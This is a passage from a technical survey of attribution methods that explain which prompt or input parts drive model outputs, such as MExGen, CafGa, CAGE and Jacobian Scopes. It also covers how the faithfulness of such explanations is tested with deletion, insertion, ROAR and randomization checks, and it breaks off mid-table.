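Jin and colleagues' second requirement, context independence, conflicts with completeness, the axiom behind IG and the Shapley value. Suppose a model outputs +2 for "good", −1 for "not" and −2 for "not good". By completeness, "good" alone must score +2 and "not" alone must score −1. Context independence keeps these scores fixed in "not good", where they add up to +1 instead of the model's output of −2. A list of word scores can satisfy both requirements only if the model has no interactions between words.

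A tree can satisfy both if it shows the interaction at each join as well as the scores. In the tree above, each word has the same score as in any other sentence, and adding the interactions of +1 and −5 to the word scores gives the output, −3. HEDGE's tree has the same word scores and reaches the same total with interactions of 0 and −4, so the sum check can't show which tree is better. It also can't detect errors in the phrase scores in the middle, because any error there raises one interaction and lowers the next by the same amount.

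An analyst using a flat list has to give up either completeness or consistent scores. An insurer who keeps completeness has to accept that the same entry can score differently for two customers. A developer checking whether a classifier has learned what "very good" means is better off with a score that stays the same from one review to the next.

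## Explaining long prompts and generated text

The attributions so far explain a number that the model produces, such as a logit. When a language model generates a free-text answer, each token has a probability, but the answer as a whole has no single score. HEDGE, for example, measures the margin between two classes, and free text has no classes. An analyst therefore has to choose a number to represent the answer. Because the prompt may run to thousands of words, the analyst also has to choose whether to score documents, sentences, phrases or words.

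### Turning an answer into a number

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the name scalarizer for a function that turns generated text into a number. If token probabilities are available, they recommend the average log-probability of the original answer. Let $y^o$ be the answer that the model gave to the original prompt, with $\ell$ tokens. For any altered prompt $x$,

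$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\big(y^o_t \mid y^o_{<t},\, x\big)$$

With the altered prompt in place, the software feeds the model the original answer one token at a time and records the probability of each next token, rather than having the model write a new answer.

Suppose a prompt contains an email thread of 20 sentences, and the model answers "On Thursday" when asked when a flight leaves. With the full thread, the two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so the average log-probability is −0.16. Without the sentence that gives the date, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the average is −1.20. The sentence's score is the difference, 1.04. If the answer were ten tokens long and removing the sentence still affected only "Thursday", the score would be only 0.21. Scores can therefore be compared within one answer, but not between answers of different lengths.

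Feeding the model its own answer also hides some of the prompt's influence. Suppose the answer is "On Thursday, so pack by Wednesday". When we delete the prompt's sentence about the flight, "Thursday" stays in place, and "Wednesday" follows mostly from it. The deletion therefore barely changes the score for "Wednesday", although the model could not have written that word without the deleted sentence.

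### When the model returns only text

Many commercial models return text without probabilities. The analyst can still run the model on the altered prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested five such similarity measures, called scalarizers.

| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sim | Similarity of the two answers' embeddings |
| BERT | How well the tokens of the two answers match, taking context into account |
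| BART | How probable a second language model finds the original answer, given the new one |
| SUMM | Nearly the same as BART, using a summarization model |
| Log NLI | How confidently a second model judges that the original answer implies the new one |

Each of these measures can miss a change that matters. A general similarity measure rates "On Friday" as very similar to "On Thursday", though a passenger who relied on the answer would miss the flight. "This week" follows logically from "On Thursday", so Log NLI can stay high even though the answer no longer gives the day.

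The text-only scalarizers also rank the parts of a prompt differently than log-probabilities do. For DistilBART, a small summarization model, the rank correlation with the log-probability scores was 0.58 for the BERT and Sim scalarizers, the highest of the five, and 0.43 for BART. For a question-answering model, all five correlations were between 0.44 and 0.47. Switching scalarizers will therefore probably change the heatmap noticeably.

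### MExGen step by step

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method, MExGen, starts with large units and examines only a few of them in detail.

1. **Segment the prompt.** Divide it into paragraphs or documents, then sentences, phrases and words. A parser finds the phrases by splitting each sentence along its grammatical tree until every piece is short enough, and then rejoins fragments such as the parts of a noun phrase. The user can exclude punctuation, instructions and template text.
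2. **Score the large units.** Remove sentences from the prompt, apply the scalarizer and calculate a score for each sentence.
3. **Select units to refine.** Rescale the scores $\xi_s$ so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes +1:

$$\psi_s = 2\,\frac{\xi_s - \min \xi}{\max \xi - \min \xi} - 1$$

   Keep the sentences that reach a threshold and are also among the $k$ highest.

4. **Score the smaller units.** Replace each selected sentence with its phrases or words, leave the other sentences whole, and score this mixed set.

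For steps 2 and 4, the researchers use three scoring methods, each requiring a number of model calls proportional to the number of units. Leave-one-out (occlusion) removes one unit at a time. C-LIME is a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time and uses each unit's coefficient in the fitted linear model as its score. L-SHAP averages the effect of removing a unit over cases in which some of its neighbours are also missing. In an earlier version of the paper, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) limited C-LIME to three removals at a time and L-SHAP to neighbours within two positions.

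Suppose the email thread has 20 sentences of 20 words each. Leave-one-out on every word takes 400 altered prompts. Starting with sentences takes 20, and then removing the words of two selected sentences one at a time takes another 40, or 60 in total. The other 18 sentences keep their scores, because removing them again would give the same result. C-LIME needs more runs because it uses about ten altered prompts per unit and must refit its linear model after the split.

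| Units scored | Leave-one-out | C-LIME, ten altered prompts per unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 words | 400 | 4,000 |
| 20 sentences, then the words of two | 60 | 200 + 580 = 780 |

Each method also needs one run on the original prompt. Refining fewer sentences takes fewer runs. Refining all 20 sentences would take 420 altered prompts with leave-one-out, slightly more than scoring the words directly.

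### How well MExGen did

The researchers tested each ranking by removing the highest-scoring parts first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for four of their eight combinations of model and dataset. Higher figures are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | SHAP's partition explainer |
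|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, short news summaries | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, longer news summaries | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, questions about a paragraph | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat the partition explainer in seven of the eight combinations, although the partition explainer had at least as many model calls. Leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind the best version. C-LIME takes about ten times as many calls per unit, so leave-one-out is a sensible first choice when the number of calls needs to be kept low.

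Asking a model which parts of the prompt it used would take even less computation. The researchers numbered the units and prompted two models to rank them by importance to the summary they had just written. On short news summaries, the ranking by Granite-3.3, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 9.5, while C-LIME using log-probabilities scored 18.9. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer, with its own ranking scoring 13.5 on longer summaries, the same as leave-one-out and just below C-LIME's 14.1. That result comes from one model, which newer ones have long overtaken, so we can't safely assume that self-explanations still do worse.

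In the human evaluation, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company compared heatmaps for DistilBART's summaries of ten news articles. When asked which heatmap better explained how the model had produced its summary, 57% chose the BERT scalarizer and 35% chose log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that text-only access may therefore lose nothing in some cases. But the participants could see only the article, the summary and the colours, so their votes show only which heatmap looked more convincing. The low rank correlations suggest that something does change when the probabilities are missing.

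Other results from the study also differ from the deletion tests. Participants rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP (p = 0.011), although the two performed almost equally in the tests. They did not rate C-LIME significantly above the partition explainer (p = 0.57), which did much worse in the tests on the same model. Although 56% preferred a mix of sentences and phrases to whole sentences, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that this difference was not significant either. Whole sentences may be detailed enough for readers like these.

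### What coarse-to-fine search misses

Suppose two emails in the thread say that the flight leaves on Thursday. If we remove either one, the model still has the other, and the average log-probability stays at −0.16. Removing both lowers it to −1.20.

| Sentences removed | Average log-probability | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| First statement of the date | −0.16 | 0 |
| Second statement of the date | −0.16 | 0 |
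| Both | −1.20 | 1.04 |

Both sentences score 0 with leave-one-out, like the two insults in the first section, although they contain the only evidence for the answer. Rescaling always turns the highest score into +1, even if it was only 0.05 and came from an irrelevant greeting. So in the next step, MExGen would refine the greeting and leave both statements of the date whole.

The other scoring methods help only in some cases. Each statement would have a Shapley value of 0.52, because whichever is added first adds 1.04 and the other adds nothing. L-SHAP approximates this if the statements are close together, but it never removes both at once if they are more than two sentences apart. C-LIME can remove any pair, but it may miss this one. If its 200 altered prompts are spread evenly over removals of one, two and three sentences, it removes both statements together only 1.4 times on average,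 and in about a quarter of runs it never does.

Repetition like this is common in long prompts. Search results often repeat the same fact, and email threads quote earlier messages. One check is to show the model each sentence alone with the question, which takes only 20 more runs for this thread. Each statement of the date then scores highly. Facts that work only in combination will still score low when shown alone, so computing both lists is useful. Another check is to delete all the low-scoring sentences together. If the answer changes, some of them mattered.

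A sentence can also score near zero while one of its words is decisive. Suppose the thread states the date once and also contains the sentence "The flight does not leave on Friday." Removing this sentence changes nothing, since the model still has the date. But removing only "not" leaves a statement that contradicts the date, and the model might switch to Friday. MExGen would not test this deletion because the sentence scored too low to be refined. Boyle and colleagues also criticize the method because it can miss important parts of lower-scoring groups.

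This omission hardly matters if we want to find the source of the answer, because the model didn't need the sentence about Friday. But "not" may be the most important word in the thread if we want to find the edits that would change the answer.

### Letting the user choose the groups

Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, lets the user decide what to refine. The user starts with words, sentences or paragraphs, then makes any stretch of text a separate group. To score the answers, the user writes a test such as "the answer contains 'no'". For each altered prompt, the tool requests ten responses and records the proportion that pass. It then estimates a Shapley value for each group.

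In a worked example, GPT-4o-mini was given a description of a restaurant that serves only steak tartare and a note from a customer who won't eat raw meat. It correctly advised against the restaurant. Scoring whole sentences highlighted the right two, but did not show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. The user therefore made phrases such as "signature and only dish" separate units and ran the analysis again. These phrases scored highly, and the tool's faithfulness measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

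In the evaluation, ten people used CafGa to create explanations for tasks including sentiment analysis and questions that combine several facts. Without further editing the explanations, four machine-learning experts then compared them with explanations from MExGen and the partition explainer and picked the most helpful.

| Explanation | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Made by a person with CafGa | 64% |
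| MExGen | 28% |
| Partition explainer | 8% |

The experts judged helpfulness, so the result doesn't show that the groups chosen by people were more faithful. The sample was also small. The people who made the explanations could change the groups after seeing the scores, which is the same risk as with an adjustable tree. CafGa displays its faithfulness measure partly to guard against this, but a user can keep changing the groups until that number rises. Saving both the first and final groupings would let a reader see how much the heatmap changed.

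The ten responses per prompt are a compromise too. If the true probability of "no" is 50%, an estimate from ten responses has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so small differences between groups may be due to chance. More responses would reduce this error, but for 20 groups the standard software allows up to 2,088 altered prompts, which already means 20,880 responses. The interactive version of CafGa uses only as many responses as it can get within a set waiting time.

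### Following influence through generated text

Models often write out intermediate steps before an answer, and a fact from the prompt may affect the answer only through those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduces CAGE, a method for tracing these indirect effects. CAGE can average token scores into sentence scores, as described in the first section. It then treats the prompt and the generated text as one sequence.

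1. For each generated sentence, score every earlier sentence, including those the model wrote itself. Any attribution method will do, such as deletion or IG.
2. Set negative scores to 0 and divide the rest by their total, so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.
3. Multiply the influences along every route from the prompt to the answer, and add up the routes.

If the table of direct influences is $A$, with one row per sentence, the total influences are

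$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The first term contains the direct effects, the second contains the effects through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because later sentences can't influence earlier ones.

Suppose that in a prompt, Ann has 3 boxes, each box holds 4 pens, and she gives away 2 pens. The model writes "She has 12 pens" and then "She has 10 left".

| Influence on | 3 boxes | 4 pens each | Gives away 2 | "She has 12 pens" |
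|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She has 12 pens" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| "She has 10 left", direct | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "She has 10 left", total from the prompt | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | |

Direct scores credit only the sentence about giving pens away. CAGE also finds the two facts that went into the intermediate step.

The researchers tested CAGE with five scoring methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and counted the share of the original sentences whose attribution was within 50% of an equal split. CAGE did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gains were largest with deletion scores, for example from 0.24 to 0.42 on the smallest Llama model. With IG on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the share fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151.

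This test favours methods that spread attribution evenly over every original sentence, but the model may not have used those sentences evenly. The inserted distractors also consisted of the words "Unrelated sentence.", which are much easier to ignore than a plausible but irrelevant fact. Deletion tests on the prompt avoid both problems. In these tests, CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the maths problems, by an average of 16%. It also did better in all 40 comparisons with the larger models on two other datasets, by an average of 11%.

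The multiplication in step 3 can still credit the wrong fact. Suppose the prompt also mentions that the pens are blue, and the model writes "She has 12 blue pens". The colour influenced this sentence, and this sentence influenced the answer, so CAGE gives the colour some credit for the answer 10, even though only the 12 mattered. Smaller units would help separate the number from the colour, but would take more computation.

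Step 2 loses information as well. Setting negative scores to 0 removes any sentence that counted against the answer. Dividing by the total hides how strongly a sentence depended on earlier text, since scores of 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.5 and 0.5, just as scores of 3 and 3 do. The researchers accept these losses because negative values can cancel or flip sign as they pass through the graph, and they report that faithfulness dropped substantially when they relaxed either rule.

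### Training a second model to explain the first

Deleting sentences takes new model calls for every explanation. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) do most of the computation in advance. They collect prompts and responses from the target model and train a much smaller network, the surrogate, to give each prompt-response pair a number called energy, which is low when the two belong together and high when they don't.

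The choice of mismatched pairs determines what the surrogate learns. When these pairs contained only responses from people or other models, the surrogate learned to recognise the target model's style. It could tell a sentence that supported the response from a distractor on the same topic only 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Adding pairs that combined part of one prompt with part of another prompt's response raised this to 95%.

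The surrogate then trains a third network, the interpreter, to select prompt sentences for a given response sentence. The selected sentences should match the response and the remaining ones should not, with a penalty for selecting too many. This objective suits repeated evidence. If the interpreter selected only one of the two statements about Thursday, the remaining one would still match the answer, so training favours selecting both.

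After training, producing an explanation takes one pass through the interpreter and no calls to the target model. The complete system has 181 million parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. But the interpreter has no access to the target model's internals and learns only which sentences are usually associated. If the target model reached the correct answer without using a relevant sentence, the interpreter would probably still attribute the answer to that sentence. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational and does not model causes.

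The comparisons with other language models are inconclusive because they measure only plausibility as judged by a language model. On responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to general questions, the interpreter's top sentence was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's highest-rated sentences in 75% of cases and among GPT-4o-mini's own top choices in 64%. On biographies that Llama-3.1 wrote from lists of facts, agreement with Llama's own choices was only 44%. The interpreter is best used to screen many responses with little compute, followed by deletion tests on the ones that matter.

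### Jacobian Scopes

An analyst who can run the model locally has a faster option for single tokens. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how strongly a small change in each input token could move the model's next-token prediction. Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, and $\mathbf{y}$ the last hidden vector, from which the model calculates its logits. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial \mathbf{y} / \partial \mathbf{x}_t$ contains all the slopes between them. For a chosen direction $\mathbf{v}$,

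$$\mathrm{Influence}_t = \lVert \mathbf{v}^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

One backward pass gives this number for every token in the prompt. In one example, it took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. The direction $\mathbf{v}$ determines what the scores explain.

| Scope | Direction | Quantity explained |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The output weights of one token | That token's logit |
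| Fisher | The direction to which the probabilities are most sensitive | The whole set of next-token probabilities |
| Temperature | The hidden vector itself | The model's confidence |

The Semantic Scope revealed a possible political bias in Llama-3.2. "Columbia" scored highest when the model described a person as "liberal", and "the South" scored highest when it described the person as "conservative". The Fisher Scope suits cases with several acceptable next words. In a translation of Dante, it traced "world" to the single Italian word "mondo", but traced the start of a more loosely translated phrase to several source words together.

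Liu and colleagues compared the scopes with IG and other baselines on six models and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German. They replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. The better of the Fisher and Temperature Scopes significantly beat the strongest baseline in 10 of 12 settings. IG did better in one, translation with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, and the remaining result was inconclusive.

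Many of the gains were small. On the smallest Llama model, the two scopes scored 1.32 on the first task, compared with 1.28 for multiplying each embedding by its gradient. IG scored 1.19, but it used only 20 points on its path, which may be too few for a language model.

Two of the three scopes still did surprisingly well without being given the correct token. Their scores are the same whichever word the analyst asks about, so they can't explain why the model preferred one word to another. The Semantic Scope's scores do depend on the word. All three scopes use slopes only at the input, so they have the weakness that led to IG. Their scores also have no sign and no meaningful total. Early tokens can score highly because models tend to direct attention to the start of a text regardless of its content. For a 100-token answer, the analyst needs 100 backward passes and a way to combine the results.

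### Which methods work through an API

| Method | What it needs from the model | Usable with a text-only API |
|---|---|---|
| MExGen with a text scalarizer | A new answer for each altered prompt | Yes |
| MExGen with log-probabilities | Probabilities for every token of the original answer | No |
| CafGa | Ten responses for each altered prompt | Yes |
| CAGE | Token probabilities, or gradients if it uses IG | No |
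| Trained surrogate | Many responses for training, then none | Yes |
| Jacobian Scopes | Gradients | No |

Some APIs also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but these are usually not enough to compute the average log-probability. When an altered prompt lacks the crucial sentence, the original token may become too unlikely to make the list, so its probability is missing where the effect is largest.

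A good starting point for a text-only API is leave-one-out on sentences, with a simple test of each response. In the email example, the test could be whether the response names Thursday. The analyst should first run the original prompt several times. If the model names Thursday in only eight of ten responses to the full thread, getting seven out of ten after removing a sentence doesn't show that the sentence matters. A trained surrogate makes sense only for someone with thousands of responses to explain, and it needs retraining when the provider replaces the model.

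## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that there is no correct answer to compare an attribution with. Analysts therefore infer faithfulness from something they can measure, usually how the model's output changes when they alter the input.

Suppose a heatmap for a photograph of a car marks the road, but blanking out the road doesn't lower the model's confidence. The attribution method may have made a mistake, but this result doesn't prove it. Either the road or the car may be enough evidence for the model, so that removing one changes nothing. The blank patch may also have added evidence of its own. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example of this last problem, in which an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background looks like a balloon to the classifier.

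### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that are still among the most popular. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to 0, a few at a time, and record the probability of the explained class after each step.
3. Continue until the whole image is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve. A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell early.

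Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. Here a large area is good.

We can work both tests by hand on the three-word example. The model classifies "not very good" as negative, so we reverse the sign of its output, which then starts at +3. For the negative classification, Shapley values rank the words "not", "very", "good", and occlusion ranks them "not", "good", "very".

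| Words deleted or inserted | Deletion, Shapley order | Deletion, occlusion order | Insertion, Shapley order | Insertion, occlusion order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Area | −1.17 | −0.50 | 1.17 | 1.50 |

Each step covers a third of the horizontal axis, and its height is the average of the outputs at its two ends. For the first column, this gives (0 − 2.5 − 1)/3 = −1.17.

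The Shapley order scores better on deletion, and the occlusion order scores better on insertion. Once "not" is gone, "good" counts against the negative reading, so the deletion score is better if "good" is removed last. While "not" is present, "good" strengthens the negative reading, so the insertion score is better if "good" is added early. The two tests measure the effect of the same word in different contexts, and neither ranking is a mistake.

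The same conflict appears on real networks. Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, shows the model thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, RISE had the best results on both tests, with 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. But *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) later reported that, on 100 ImageNet photographs, IG beat RISE on deletion (0.029 against 0.044) and lost clearly on insertion (0.27 against 0.50).

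One explanation, from *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), is that deletion favours sharp maps, which concentrate on the few pixels that break the prediction, while insertion favours spread-out maps, which restore more of the supporting context. With smaller patches, the paper's own method improved slightly on deletion, from 0.097 to 0.090, but worsened on insertion, from 0.402 to 0.340. Comparing a pixel method with a region method on one of these tests may therefore measure little more than the size of the parts.

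### Testing the sizes of the scores

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. In the example, scores of 100, 50 and 1 would do exactly as well as the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity that also tests the sizes. For an attribution $\phi$ and a random alteration $I$ that the analyst subtracts from the input,

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\right]$$

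The first term is the change predicted from the scores, and the second is the actual change in the model's output. For instance, according to the Shapley values, removing "good" from "not very good" should change the output by the word's score of +0.33. The actual change is −2, so the squared error is 5.44.

| Alteration | Shapley values | Occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one word, averaged over the three words | 4.72 | 0 |
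| Remove all three words | 0 | 36 |

Occlusion predicts single deletions exactly because its scores are measured by making those deletions, while the Shapley values exactly predict the effect of removing the whole phrase because they satisfy completeness. Which method does better therefore depends on the alterations tested. An analyst should choose alterations that match how the attribution will be used, such as removing whole documents if users will do that.

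Cui and Fan reject all removal tests. They would instead judge a method by how closely its scores add up to the change in the model's output from a stated baseline. This is the sum check again, and it doesn't test how a method divides the total among the features.

### How the test's baseline changes the ranking

Every removal test has its own baseline, the value that replaces a removed feature. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods, across 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 baselines, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much between baselines that a researcher could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

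The problem arises even in a linear model, where the effect of each feature is known. Suppose the model computes $3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $(1, 5)$. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first, with slopes of 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. IG from a baseline of zeros ranks $x_2$ first, with scores of 3 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$.

| How the test removes a feature | Output when $x_1$ goes first | Output when $x_2$ goes first | Better ranking |
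|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 3, 0 | IG |
| Lower it by 0.5 | 8, 6.5, 6 | 8, 7.5, 6 | Gradient |

Picard and colleagues prove the first result for all linear models. When the test replaces removed features with zeros, the best order ranks features by weight times value, as IG, occlusion and RISE all do. They also claim that the gradient's order is best if the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, but that proof has a sign error. Such noise never lowers a feature's value, so with positive weights it raises the output, and the best deletion order is the reverse of the gradient's. Their general point still holds, because with noise the best order depends only on the weights, not on the values.

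Insertion gave much more stable rankings on ResNet-50, but for a worrying reason: on average, 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by the distance between its late-layer features and those of the nearest training image. Insertion starts from an image containing only the baseline, so it favours whichever method restores a familiar image fastest. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score comes while the image is still fairly normal.

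A good baseline for testing would remove the information and keep the image close to the training data. None of the existing baselines did both. Those that lowered the logits most, a sign that they had removed the evidence for any class, also moved the images furthest from the training data. Baselines that moved the images less left information in them.

Filling the gap with a realistic generated patch doesn't solve this. Picard and colleagues use the well-known case of a classifier that recognises animals by the snow behind them. If an attribution correctly marks the snow and the test deletes it, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The prediction stays the same, so the correct attribution fails the test.

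They propose computing a baseline for each network by searching for an image that makes all the inputs to the network's last layer zero. This baseline offered a better trade-off than the standard ones. However, the search isn't guaranteed to find the best image, and a better trade-off doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

Another proposed remedy is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, but rankings by this difference were also unstable in Picard and colleagues' tests with 10 baselines and 12 methods. DiffID, which Kim and colleagues used to compare integration paths, is the same kind of difference, so its rankings may be unstable too. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, deletion was as unstable as on ResNet-50, and insertion was less stable.

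### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to remove the problem of unfamiliar images by training on them. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting.
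4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means that the removed pixels held more information.

Results for random pixels show why retraining matters. ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on normal ImageNet photographs. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but after retraining on such images it recovered to 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike the training data, rather than from lost information.

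The study became known for finding that three standard methods, gradients, guided backpropagation and IG, did worse than a random choice of pixels on three image collections. Squaring the scores made them slightly better than random, probably because pixels with large negative scores then count as important. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. IG also did poorly in later tests on the small images of CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, starting with those IG ranked highest. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) concludes from a similar result that satisfying axioms is not enough and that methods need benchmarks.

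These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Hooker and colleagues ran IG with 25 steps and a black baseline, and the benchmark is itself biased. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of randomly removing pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which uses any information about the model.

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
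|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours but not a missing block. A method with smooth maps therefore does better on ROAR whether or not it has found the regions the model relies on. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring the maps of nine methods and control rankings. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such confounds. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already reported the same effect from smoothing one of its own maps.

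The other objection is that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the attributions. For example, if the table contains an applicant's salary twice and the model uses only the first copy, a faithful attribution gives that copy all the credit. When the first copy is removed and the model is retrained, the new model uses the second copy. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful attribution fails the test.

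Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original model used the removed features. They accept that redundancy can hide a good attribution, and recommend removing features at several levels and looking for a sudden drop once every copy is gone. In the salary table, though, the attribution gives the second copy a score of 0, so accuracy drops only when the test starts removing columns the model ignores. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that deletion measures one particular model, which is what an auditor of a deployed model needs, whereas ROAR mostly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

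### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that keeps the input fixed and replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. The attributions are then compared with the originals. If an attribution stays the same once all the weights are random, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

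A companion test shuffles the training labels and trains a second network until it has memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training set. An attribution that hardly differs between this network and the original doesn't depend on the relation between images and labels.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, gave almost the same maps however many layers were randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which produces convincing pictures without using a model.

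IG's result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With signed scores, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of the bird in one photograph remained visible. The cause is the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula, as an example with three pixels shows.

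| | Pixel of value 1 | Pixel of value 0.5 | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| IG score | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average slope, random network | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG score | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two networks' maps rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value, giving a correlation of 1, but in the opposite order by signed value, giving −1. Both maps show bright pixels as strong and black ones as blank because they follow the brightness of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey's table lists IG as passing both randomization tests, which hides the difference between the absolute and signed results. An analyst who displays absolute values should use them in the test.

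Later studies questioned the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that IG's rank correlation drops close to zero once the last layer is random, but notes that results depend on how the random weights are drawn. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that they also depend on the task. It used constructed images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the correct object and produced clearly different maps on a random network. If a photograph contains a single object, a trained network and an edge detector may both mark that object, so similar maps are weaker evidence of a fault than Adebayo and colleagues supposed.

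Passing a weight-randomization test is also weak evidence that an attribution is faithful. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomized all the weights of a small network and found that every method it compared passed, including its own hierarchical one. A useless method that ignored the image and turned the weights into random scores would pass as well.

### Planting the answer

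Researchers can generate data in which they know which features are informative. Hooker and colleagues did this to check ROAR, fitting a linear model to data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the label. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones remained.

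For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that plants a shortcut in the training data. A version for film reviews would go like this:

1. Invent a word, such as "zorp", and add it to some of the training reviews, always with a positive label.
2. Train the classifier.
3. Add "zorp" to unseen negative reviews. If most of the predictions become positive, the model relies on the word. If they don't, the model hasn't learned the shortcut, and the test can't continue.
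4. Explain those predictions and record how often "zorp" ranks first.

Step 3 is essential because the model may not use a pattern planted in the data. This is the only one of these tests in which a failure points fairly clearly to the attribution method, because the model's reliance on "zorp" is already established.

A planted shortcut is usually much simpler than what the model does elsewhere, so a method that finds a single decisive word may still fail on "not very good". Sarpong and Commey advise matching the planted pattern to the suspected fault. To test a method on phrases, a researcher could make the label positive only when two invented words occur together and negative when either occurs alone, then check whether the method identifies the pair.

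### What changes for groups

The horizontal axis of a deletion curve is ambiguous when groups differ in size. Suppose a prompt contains a 20-word sentence that adds 2 to the output and a 4-word sentence that adds 1, and the two don't interact.

| Horizontal axis | Area, long sentence deleted first | Area, short sentence deleted first |
|---|---|---|
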